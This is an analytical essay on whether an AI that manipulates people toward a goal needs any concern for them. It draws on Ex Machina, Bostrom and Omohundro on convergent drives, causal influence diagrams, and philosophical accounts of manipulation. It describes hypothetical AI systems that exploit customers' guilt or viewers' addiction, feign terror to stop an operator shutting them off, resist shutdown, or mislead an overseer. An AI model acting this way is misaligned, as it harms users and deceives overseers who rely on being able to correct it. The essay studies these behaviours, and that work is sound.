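# Manipulation by an AI in pursuit of a goal, and whether it requires concern for the person

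## What the question asks

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a machine manipulates a man in order to escape. Caleb, a programmer, wins a week at the remote house of Nathan, the head of the company he works for. Nathan has built a robot, Ava, with a woman's face and form, and keeps her confined to an apartment. He wants Caleb to talk with her and judge whether she really thinks. Over several conversations, Ava shows affection for Caleb and warns him that Nathan is a liar. Caleb learns that Nathan intends to wipe her memory, and secretly alters the security system so that the doors will open during a power cut. Ava gets out, kills Nathan and leaves Caleb trapped inside, ignoring his pleas.

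In *Ex Machina*, Nathan tells Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could use him to escape. In the line that opens Bright Lights Film Journal's *A Good Game of Chess*, Nathan lists both manipulation and empathy among the means she needed. This odd pairing raises the question of whether a machine that exploits someone's sympathy must feel anything for him, or care what happens to him.

Viewers disagree about Ava. The critic in Bright Lights Film Journal compares her to a chess computer, which can make good moves without knowing what chess is, and finds it unclear whether she has the feelings she professes. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, Garland described her as a sentient prisoner who does what her escape requires, and whose empathy is with other machines rather than with the two men. Yet in Robinson (2015), *Alex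 Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions*, he put Ava's inner emotional life among the things he would rather not settle. The two interviews are somewhat inconsistent, but the first usefully separates having feelings from having them for Caleb. A creature could dread being erased and be fond of its own kind, yet still leave him locked in.

### Where a system's goals come from

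Ava wants to be free because a screenwriter gave her that wish. For an actual AI system, a goal, or objective, is what the system's choices tend to bring about, or what its makers trained it to score well on. Neither meaning implies that the system desires anything. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. If Ava's final goal is to be outside, then gaining Caleb's trust is an instrumental goal, as is getting the identity card she takes from Nathan to open the last door.

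Present AI systems get most of their goals from training or from instructions that someone types in. Programmers seldom write these goals line by line. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Engineers choose how to score actions, but training may find behaviour that scores well and that none of them had thought of.

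A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which is enough for it to write and converse. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, using scores based on people's ratings of its answers or its success at set tasks. Anyone using the finished model can then give it a goal in ordinary words, such as booking a flight or keeping a customer.

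Suppose a company builds a chat assistant to handle subscription cancellations and rewards it for each customer who stays. If lonely customers stay more often after a message about how much everyone will miss them, training will strengthen messages of that kind, although nobody at the company decided to exploit loneliness. The assistant may also learn to pursue something other than retention. For example, it may learn to drag out conversations because long conversations in training happened to end with the customer staying.

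### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Is the message about being missed manipulative? A working definition of manipulation is getting someone to act by working on their beliefs, feelings or weaknesses, without regard to whether they have good reason to act that way. Philosophers have proposed many rival definitions, but most agree on what to contrast manipulation with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion. The entry takes a case that can illustrate all three from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King.

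A patient needs a drug but does not want to take it. A doctor who explains what the drug does, and what is likely to happen without it, is using rational persuasion, because the patient gets reasons that bear on his choice and can weigh them. A doctor who threatens him with something no sensible person would risk is using coercion. In a case between these two, the doctor lets the patient see that refusing will upset her. The patient is intimidated and agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward, and he has learned nothing about the drug.

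Faden, Beauchamp and King count the middle case as manipulation. The working definition fits it less clearly, because the doctor may know that the patient has good reason to take the drug. It fits best if she would have pressed just as hard for a useless drug, since "without regard" can fairly be read to mean that the influence would have been the same without the good reasons. The chat assistant easily meets that condition. It earns the same reward for keeping a customer who is better off staying as for keeping one who can no longer afford the subscription, so training gives it no reason to treat the two differently.

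Manipulation does not require lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, and several of them, such as charm, guilt and nagging, can work without a false statement. Much of what Ava tells Caleb is true, including that Nathan is deceiving him and that she is in danger. Caleb may even have had good moral reason to let her out. But he had no good reason to stake his life on her goodwill, and her plan worked only as long as he did not notice this.

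### Three senses of caring

Whether Ava cared about Caleb depends on what "caring" means. In everyday use, the word covers at least three things that a system could have separately.

One of them is attention, which means tracking what someone believes, feels and is likely to do. Ava has plenty of it. In SlashFilm's *Alex Garland And Oscar Isaac Explain And Dissect The Ending*, Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, says she can read any passing expression and knows when someone is lying. If attention counts as caring, then Ava cares a great deal, as does any competent con artist.

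Instrumental consideration means treating a person well only because, and only as long as, it serves the objective. Ava is warm towards Caleb while he can open the doors. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine that far exceeds human beings in reasoning and whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If its makers arranged matters so that promoting human welfare was its best route to more decimals, it would promote human welfare. Once it expected more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would turn on people at once. Until then the good treatment would be real and people would benefit from it, but they would be wrong to expect it to last.

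Concern, by contrast, means giving weight to a person's good for that person's own sake. Ava leaves Caleb locked in as soon as she no longer needs him, which is evidence that she has no concern for him. The evidence is not conclusive, because a prisoner afraid of recapture might abandon someone she cared about. Isaac wonders whether the machine might be selectively empathetic, as human beings are, feeling for one person and not for another. Nothing in the film requires such a generous reading, but nothing requires us to think that Ava is hostile and wants Caleb to suffer, either. Indifference, which gives his good no weight for or against, explains the locked door just as well.

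An agent can move from instrumental consideration of others to concern for them. Bostrom points out that an agent may have instrumental reasons to change its own final goals. If others will not deal with it because they doubt its promises, it might benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal, provided that they can verify the change. He also mentions people who decide to have a child, who may not value the future child much at the time but can predict that they will come to value it for its own sake. So concern can have a self-interested origin, but it is distinguished by continuing after it stops benefiting the agent.

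The chat assistant has attention in the sense defined if it picks up signs of a customer's loneliness and adjusts its messages to them. It will be considerate as long as that keeps customers. It is harder to know whether it has any concern for them. The reward contains no term for the customer's good, so any concern it has came from somewhere else, perhaps from the human writing used to train the underlying language model.

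### Intelligence and benevolence

The idea that a machine could use people without feeling anything about them is older than today's language models. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The economist Caplan (2016) quotes and responds to a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it left a person alive, because it could have made paperclips from the same matter.

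The image of people as atoms to be used needs some adjustment for manipulation. Ava needs Caleb alive, moving freely about the house and well disposed towards her, so she has to study him. Unlike a system that treats people as raw material, one that needs their help can't ignore what they think. It may therefore be indifferent to their good and still take a very close interest in their state of mind.

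Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any degree of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. If he is right, a mind could understand someone very well and still give his good no weight, though this may seem implausible. He allows for some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

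The natural objection comes from moral internalism, the view that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without being moved to some degree to refrain from it. If internalism is true, and there are moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover, then the machine would discover that Caleb's life matters and be moved accordingly, so high intelligence would bring some benevolence. Yudkowsky's statement of the thesis, which Caplan quotes, includes the claim that moral internalism is false. Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice but was unsure about the rest.

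David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails immediately, but Bostrom does not think the thesis needs so strong a premise. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other standing desires strong enough to override them. Or it might be extremely good at planning and never arrive at those particular beliefs, because fully understanding moral facts takes some further faculty that planning does not. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be superb at working out how to get what he wants.

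This reply seems to succeed, though partly because it defines intelligence narrowly. A moral internalist can accept it and add that a machine without benevolence would be less than fully rational. That would not help Caleb, since Ava escapes through her skill at planning. The more serious limitation is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in this universe, but this is also a claim about possibility. Neither version implies anything about which goals training will produce in a model that has learned from human writing.

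*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference, had earlier made a separate argument that comes closer to a prediction. Omohundro argued that certain subgoals will generally help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. A system is less likely to succeed if someone switches it off or rewrites its goal, and more likely to succeed if it has more resources. So advanced systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves and their goals and to acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom, who developed the same idea, disliked the word because it suggests an inner tug that people feel and sometimes resist. He remarked that most people see that they had better fill in a tax return, though hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

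Winning a person's trust can serve the convergent subgoals that Bostrom discusses, though it is not one of them, when that person controls the system's off switch or the resources it needs. This does not imply that the system will manipulate the person, since it might get what it needs by asking openly or offering something in return. Bostrom cautions that one can foresee the subgoals without foreseeing the particular actions a system will take to reach them.

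### Two questions

Someone who asks whether manipulation requires concern for the person might have two different questions in mind. The first is the causal question of whether a system with no concern for someone, and perhaps no feelings at all, can find out what moves him and use it to get its way. Evidence on this can come from the structure of incentives, from people who understand others without sympathy, and from experiments on AI systems.

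The second question is conceptual. If such a system does all this and the person does what serves its goal, has it manipulated them or only done something with the same effect? The critic's chess computer is relevant again, because some would hesitate to say that Ava manipulated anyone if she has no idea what she is doing, even though Caleb is still behind the door. The working definition does not settle this, because "without regard" can describe both a schemer who ignores someone's reasons and a thing that could never have considered them. For example, a sunset may put a man in the mood to propose without regard to whether he should, but nobody would call that manipulation.

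## How a goal makes a person an obstacle or a resource

A system that gives no weight to a person's welfare can still have an incentive to influence them, because their actions may raise or lower its score. AI safety researchers represent such situations with causal influence diagrams, which show what a decision can affect and which of those effects matter to the score. The diagrams don't represent any feelings in the system, so they help show how much of its behaviour the pursuit of a goal alone can explain.

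### Decisions, causes and scores

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses three types of node. A square decision node represents what the system chooses. Round chance nodes represent things it does not choose directly, such as the weather or somebody's mood. A diamond-shaped utility node represents the score. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at the tail causally affects the one at the head. An arrow into a decision node means that the system can observe the variable at the tail before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

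*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast and then decides whether to water his lawn. He wants green grass. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, so he would gain from controlling it. But his sprinkler affects only the grass, so nobody should expect him to try.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its score by influencing that variable. Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced the concept in *Agent Incentives* (2021), along with a way to test for it on a diagram. A path of arrows, all pointing forwards, must lead from the decision through the variable to the utility, which means that the agent can affect the variable and the variable affects the score. Mr Jones has no such incentive over the weather, because he cannot affect it. If he does not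 mind whether the sprinkler also soaks a neighbour's cat, he has no such incentive over that either, because it does not affect his score.

Incentives are a better guide to what an agent will do when they exclude outcomes it cannot affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to bring that about.

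Carey and colleagues also give an exact definition of what they call a control incentive. Suppose that a system already follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing, based on what it observes, that earns the highest expected score. Now imagine that one variable, X, responds as if the system had made some other choice, d, while everything else responds to its actual choice. The system has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible situation and some d for which the expected score would be different. In symbols, E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U], where U is the score and E is its average over all chance outcomes.

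The path is therefore necessary for an incentive, whatever probabilities and scores are assigned to the diagram. It does not guarantee one, because only some assignments produce the incentive, and the true one may not be among them.

### The customer and the programmer

The chat assistant that handles subscription cancellations deals with people who stand in its way. Its decision is which message to send. In a simple diagram, the message affects how guilty the customer feels about leaving, her guilt affects whether she cancels, and her choice fixes the score:

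message → guilt → choice to stay or cancel → retention score

Ava's situation in *Ex Machina* is different, because she needs Caleb to do something that she cannot do herself:

conversation → Caleb's trust → his change to the security system → open doors → Ava outside

The customer is an obstacle because she will lower the score if the assistant leaves her alone. Caleb is a resource, and if left alone he will probably do nothing useful. The two diagrams still have the same shape, and in both, everything between the decision and the score passes the path test, including guilt and trust. So a system can have an incentive to control what someone feels even if it gives those feelings no weight for their own sake.

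The exact definition gives the same result. Suppose the assistant sends the message about being missed and the customer stays because of it. If the message had made her feel only as guilty as a plain confirmation would, with its other direct effects unchanged, she would have left and the score would have fallen. The assistant therefore has an incentive to influence her guilt. The message also affects her savings, since she goes on paying, but the score would have been the same if her savings alone had been what they would be after a plain confirmation. This would change if she might run out of money and stop paying. The diagram shows indifference to her savings by having no arrow from them to the score. Hostility would add an arrow by which her losses raised the score, and concern would add one by which they lowered it.

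The assistant can also use a customer's loneliness without causing it, if what the customer has typed contains signs of it. Everitt and Fox's group call this value of information. The forecast is useful to Mr Jones because he can water more when the day will be sunny. Signs of loneliness are useful to the assistant for the same reason if lonely customers respond to one message and busy customers to another.

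These diagrams represent the person much as they represent the weather. The customer's choice is a chance node, with a fixed tendency to respond to each message in a certain way. This simplification is often reasonable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the analysis may fail when other agents in the situation adapt. A customer who has read about the trick, or fallen for it once, may cancel faster when they get the same message.

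A system can have an incentive to influence someone without having an incentive to manipulate him. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that use reinforcement learning to choose the order of a student's maths exercises. Such a system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. Similarly, the assistant might keep a customer by telling her about a cheaper plan she had overlooked, which would also influence her choice by changing her beliefs. But the retention score gives the assistant no reason to prefer this to making her feel guilty, unless it works more often.

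### From incentive to behaviour

Even when the incentive is real, the behaviour may never appear. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons, including too little data, training or model capacity. Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change in behaviour lowers the score although some very different behaviour would raise it. If the assistant never tries a message about being missed, training can't reinforce it.

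In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that chose political content for users whose preferences could shift in response. They wanted to test whether it would learn to change the users so that later recommendations scored higher. They avoided deep Q-learning, a common method that relies on a neural network, because it might have settled on a harmless policy even if a manipulative one would have scored higher. With a simpler form of Q-learning, the recommender learned to shift preferences. For one user, it spent much of the second quarter of the episode making left-wing content more rewarding to recommend, and then recommended mostly that.

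The exception was the simulated centrist, whose preferences the recommender had no noticeable power to change and did not try to change. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that a system's incentives depend on its power to influence people. If changing someone is impossible, or would lose the system more than it gains, the system has no incentive to try. If influence is easy, there will often be an incentive, because so many scores depend in some way on what people do. Path tests miss this difference of degree because they only check whether a path exists. If a system becomes more persuasive, manipulation can go from a waste of effort to the best available policy, even if the diagram and the objective stay the same.

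A longer planning horizon can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one that plans over many steps might do so gradually. Winning trust usually takes time as well. Suppose a friendly, undemanding conversation earns the assistant 1 point less today than pressing the customer hard, but 3 points more tomorrow. If tomorrow's points count for nine tenths of today's, the friendly conversation comes out ahead by −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 points. If only today counts, it comes out 1 point behind, and the assistant will press the customer.

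*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this point with causal influence diagrams. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of present and future rewards, so at each step the system has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The paper's proposed method optimises only the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action is likely to be later. This removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but not the incentive to mislead the overseer now, for example by making a bad action look promising.

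Shorter horizons are not always safer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and leaves more time to benefit from them. But it also cites cases in which one-step horizons create incentives to influence people, and an argument that a longer horizon can remove some of those incentives. Clickbait may be one example, since it earns a click at once but may annoy people in the long run. The paper reports that platforms first became interested in optimising long-term measures partly because they wanted to reduce clickbait. However, optimising those measures also makes slower and less noticeable forms of manipulation worth learning.

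### Intended means and side effects

A system's intentions are its reasons for acting, as distinct from its incentives, which are what it would benefit from doing. According to the first version of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She intends their growth, because she would be just as happy not to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

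The definition separates the effects that explain an action from those that merely come with it. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't set the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still set it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn.

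In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot has the goal of fetching coffee. It must obtain beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. By the definition, it intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed anyway. If nobody could switch it off, it would stop resisting. This illustrates Omohundro's argument about self-protection. The robot resists without any fear of being switched off, because it gives staying on only as much weight as fetching the coffee requires.

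If a person reaches for the switch, the robot could block the way, hide the switch or talk the person out of pressing it. In each case, the robot would intend that the person not press it. The definition applies in the same way to locking a door and to appealing to someone's feelings.

### The recommender and the viewer's weakness

Ward and colleagues adapt Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender into a simpler example. A viewer prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender can infer which from his past behaviour. It can offer a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The viewer watches only what matches his taste or is addictive. The recommender scores 1 if he watches and 0 if he does not. It scores 1 whether it always matches his taste or always shows him addictive content, so the objective favours neither.

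Suppose the recommender settles on addictive content, which earns 1. We can tell whether it intends the viewer to watch by comparing this with always showing comedy, which would earn 0.5 on average. If the viewer were sure to watch whatever came on, always showing comedy would also earn 1, so the recommender intends him to watch. If he had fallen asleep with the app running and the score counted this as watching, he would have "watched" no matter what the recommender chose, so it would not have intended that outcome.

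Real recommenders do not know people's tastes perfectly. Suppose this one guesses correctly 80% of the time. Matching now earns a reward of 0.8 and addictive content still earns 1, so the best policy is to exploit the addiction. If the viewer were sure to watch, matching would also earn 1, and the recommender would have no reason to prefer addictive content. The viewer would only need to be sure to watch in the 20% of cases where the recommender guesses wrong, because those cases give the addictive policy its advantage.

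The variation also shows how a path can exist without an incentive. If we add a chance node for the viewer's craving between the content and his decision to watch, a path runs from the recommender's decision through craving to its score, whether or not its guesses are perfect. When the guesses are perfect, one of the two best policies doesn't use craving, so there is no instrumental control incentive over it. The incentive appears once the guesses are sometimes wrong, because the only best policy then depends on craving. The recommender's objective is the same in both cases, and so is its attitude to the viewer, if it can be said to have one.

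Ward and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who is not tempted by addictive content and watches only what he likes. Addictive content earns 0 with this user.

| Situation | Matching the viewer's taste | Addictive content | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste known perfectly, viewer susceptible | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Taste guessed correctly 80% of the time, viewer susceptible | 0.8 | 1 | Addictive content |
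| Taste guessed correctly 80% of the time, viewer not susceptible | 0.8 | 0 | Matching |

In the last row, the recommender gives the viewer what he likes as often as it can, because he has no weakness it could exploit to serve its goal better. This is instrumental consideration, although someone who saw only that row might mistake it for concern. If he had such a weakness, the recommender would exploit it.

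### A false plea for sympathy

The same test applies to a system that exploits someone's sympathy. Suppose an operator decides to stop a software agent partway through a long computing task. The agent scores 1 if it finishes and 0 otherwise. It could honestly ask for more time, which would work six times out of ten. Or it could write that it is terrified of being switched off and beg her to wait, which would always work. The plea would be false, because nothing in the system corresponds to terror.

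The plea earns 1 and the honest request earns 0.6. If the operator were certain to let the task finish after an honest request, the request would also earn 1, so the agent intends her compliance. If an honest request were certain to arouse the same sympathy as the plea, she would comply and the request would be just as good, so the agent also intends her sympathy. The agent intends both as means to finishing the task.

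Later the operator learns that the plea was false and feels humiliated. Suppose an honest request were certain to humiliate her just as much. Its chance of success would still be six in ten, so the plea would still serve the agent's goal better. Her humiliation therefore does not help explain the agent's choice, and is a side effect in the same sense as Alice's car.

Suppose instead that the agent is hostile and scores an extra 0.5 if she ends up humiliated. The plea now earns 1.5. An honest request would earn 1 if only her compliance were certain, 1.1 if only her humiliation were, and the same 1.5 if both were. Ward and colleagues refine their definition for cases like this, where an agent has several reasons and no single one is enough. Under the refined definition, an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them would make the alternative just as good, but guaranteeing only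 some of them would not. The hostile agent therefore intends both her compliance and her humiliation.

However, pity can itself be painful. If the plea works by making the operator miserable at the thought of switching the agent off, then her misery helps the agent reach its goal. Even an agent without any hostility would intend that misery as a means, though it would be equally content to succeed without it. For such an agent, only hurt that doesn't help it reach the goal, such as her later humiliation, is a side effect. Ava's treatment of Caleb is hard to classify for the same reason. If a free Caleb might have raised the alarm, then leaving him locked in may have been part of her plan. Otherwise it was a side effect.

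Calling a harm unintended in this sense does not excuse it. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which requires that the agent want the outcome, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the agent wants. Someone who bombs an aeroplane for the insurance indirectly intends the deaths of those on board. Ward and colleagues deliberately capture only direct intent, so an agent that predicted the operator's humiliation with near certainty would count as having the same intentions towards her as one that didn't foresee it. This is a serious omission when judging how dangerous or blameworthy a system is.

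An agent can intend to get someone to comply without manipulating them. The agent that honestly asked for more time would also intend the operator to comply. Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one of four elements in accounts of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

In these examples the score and the effects of each action are given. An outsider may not know a real system's objective or its world model (its representation of what causes what), and both matter to the definition. Ward and colleagues repeat a philosophers' story about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

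Carroll and colleagues note that world models are often implicit and hard to access in language models and in model-free reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions are rewarded without learning a model of their consequences. They add that a system might divide up the world differently from people, so its planning would not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if it had that effect. Knowing the reward function would not remove the difficulty. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents can intend outcomes, because they necessarily have a reward function, but that separating those outcomes from side effects is not straightforward. It also concedes that it seems contradictory to say an agent intends outcomes while having no idea what its actions lead to.

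Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition to avoid some of these difficulties. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system then behaves differently. If it does, that is evidence that the system intended the outcome. They tried this informally on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get the user to say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. When the user said "banana" unprompted, it stopped hinting, but when the user said "apple", it carried on. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey", as a means of getting them to say "banana", and then moved on to "banana" itself.

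Ward and colleagues also apply the behavioural test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game. Those experiments show that a system may not intend what its designers rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By the behavioural test, it had never intended to get the coin.

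The behavioural test and the original definition agree only if the system would respond optimally to every such change and would change its behaviour only to score higher. Language models may not meet these conditions. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had therefore intended to teach him, which is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the new wording may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case it might have intended to teach him after all.

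A test of the false plea would face the same problem. One could tell the agent that its operator has already agreed to let the task finish, and see whether it still begs. If it stops, it was probably begging to get her agreement, though the new information might have affected it in some other way. If it continues, it may be imitating how frightened people write, regardless of what the operator does.

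*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition, which it calls "behavioral rather than mentalistic", and applies it to a system's design. On this approach, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. A similar test may be the best available for the chat assistant, which might have no representation of guilt and no plan when it writes that everyone will miss the customer. But if customers had been certain to stay whatever it wrote, that message would have had no advantage in training, so their staying is part of why the assistant sends it.

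## What manipulation requires of the manipulator's mind

Suppose the chat assistant plans nothing and feels nothing when it writes that everyone will miss the customer. If she stays out of guilt, has it manipulated her? That depends on whether manipulation is a kind of influence, which almost anything might exert, or an act that requires a particular state of mind.

### Definitions by method or effect

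Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A system with no mind could influence people in this way, although Susser and his co-authors also write of doing it intentionally.

One counterexample is an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) takes the case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. The buyers may know what the agent is doing and still like the house better. Klenk also objects to the definition on moral grounds. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, which makes victims partly responsible for fighting it by learning to spot it. He thinks the responsibility should lie with the manipulators.

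Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. This definition fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, but it doesn't fit teenagers who press a friend to smoke. The friend may be right that they will think less of him if he refuses, and he may be no more worried about it than he should be.

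Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whose standards count. Noggle (1996) and Claudia Mills hold that manipulators try to induce what they themselves regard as a faulty belief or a bad reason. Jason Hanna holds that the belief or reason must actually be faulty. The disagreement matters a great deal for machines, because a system with no view about which fears are warranted can easily cause an unwarranted fear but cannot set out to cause one that it thinks is unwarranted.

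Other accounts start from cases of pressure, such as those of the teenagers and the doctor who let her patient see that she would be upset if the patient refused the drug. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressure when he drops a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Most writers on pressure would accept this, since they claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

An obvious solution is to count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. Joel Rudinow similarly defined manipulation in 1978 as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Klenk objects that such a list has the faults of each item on it and does not explain what the items have in common. More recently, Noggle proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against his own better judgement, as the friend does if he smokes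 while thinking that he shouldn't. Noggle concedes that it remains to be seen whether pressure always works this way.

All of these effects can occur without a mind behind them. A sunset, for example, can lead a man to propose to the wrong person, but it does not manipulate him. A definition of manipulation that mentions only the effect on the target is therefore too broad, and must also include something about the source.

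### Manipulators who do not know what they are doing

In a 2014 essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get the other person to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it. On her view, they need not be aware that they have this aim, nor must they intend to lead the target astray.

Kate Manne supports a similar conclusion with the story of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, yet as Manne tells the story, it seems right to call the gifts a manipulative attempt to produce guilt. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

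Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can consistently deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but this view fits poorly with other cases. Small children seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require, and people who manipulate out of habit seem to do it without forming such intentions.

However, Manne's example does not show that something without a mind can manipulate, because Joan still has a motive, even though she is unaware of it. We call her gifts manipulative because we suspect that her wishes and grievances explain them. If we learned that a computer error had sent the gifts, we would withdraw the charge, even if the relatives felt just as guilty.

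Baron's account is also hard to apply to the assistant. The assistant has an aim in the functional sense, but recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one knows or ought to know about. A company that rewards retention without checking how its assistant achieves it may well be reckless, but it is much less clear that the assistant itself could be.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's definition of manipulation does not require awareness of any kind. Influence is manipulative when it aims at some goal and the manipulator did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the target. A fraudster who poses as a child in distress to get money from a parent wants a message that works. On the trickery account, he counts as manipulating the parent because he intends to deceive, whereas on Klenk's account it is because he would use whatever worked, which in this case is deception.

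Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. He renamed it indifference because manipulators often plan with great care and are careless only about whether the target sees good reasons. Indifference in this sense is therefore different from indifference to the person's good.

The definition can cover people who did not intend to trick anyone. Some website owners use software that tries several page designs on visitors and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That page may well manipulate customers. Klenk thinks we can still say that the owner acted manipulatively, because he did not care how the page got its results.

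Klenk also gives the definition a functional reading, which does not require the source to have intentions. In this sense, animals and automated systems can have goals, and a means of influence can have a function. The function of a video platform's offer of another video, for example, may be to keep people watching. If revealing reasons is not its function, the offer is manipulative. This reading excludes the sunset, which has no goal, but still covers the assistant.

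Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this person. An assistant with that aim might have told the customer what she would lose by cancelling and what she would save. It would not have written that everyone will miss her, so the difference is a sign of manipulation.

But the test and the definition can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the assistant tells a customer about a cheaper plan that suits her better, but only because doing so tends to retain customers like her. An assistant that aimed to reveal reasons would have sent the same message, so the message passes the test. It is still manipulative by the definition, because its effect on retention, rather than an aim of revealing reasons, explains why the assistant sent it. It seems odd to say that the assistant manipulated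 her by giving her accurate and useful advice.

Klenk also worries that all generative AI might be manipulative by definition, in which case the word would no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. One way to reduce this problem is to apply the definition to the assistant's policy rather than to each message. A policy of sending whatever keeps customers is manipulative, even if some customers only ever receive good advice. Those customers have no complaint yet, but they have no assurance that the next message will be good advice too.

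### Reasons and welfare

On Klenk's view, someone manipulates only if they don't care whether the target can see the reasons for and against the choice. Caring about that is different from caring about the target's good, and manipulation does not require the manipulator to care about the target.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may be deeply concerned for her, and the tactic may do her a great deal of good. It is still manipulative if he chose it because it would work and would have chosen it whether or not it helped her see her reasons. Many people also think he would have done better to find another way, even if he was right to intervene.

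Someone can also lack concern for you without manipulating you. For example, a colleague who cannot bear bad arguments might set out the evidence about a job offer fairly and completely, without caring whether the job makes you happy.

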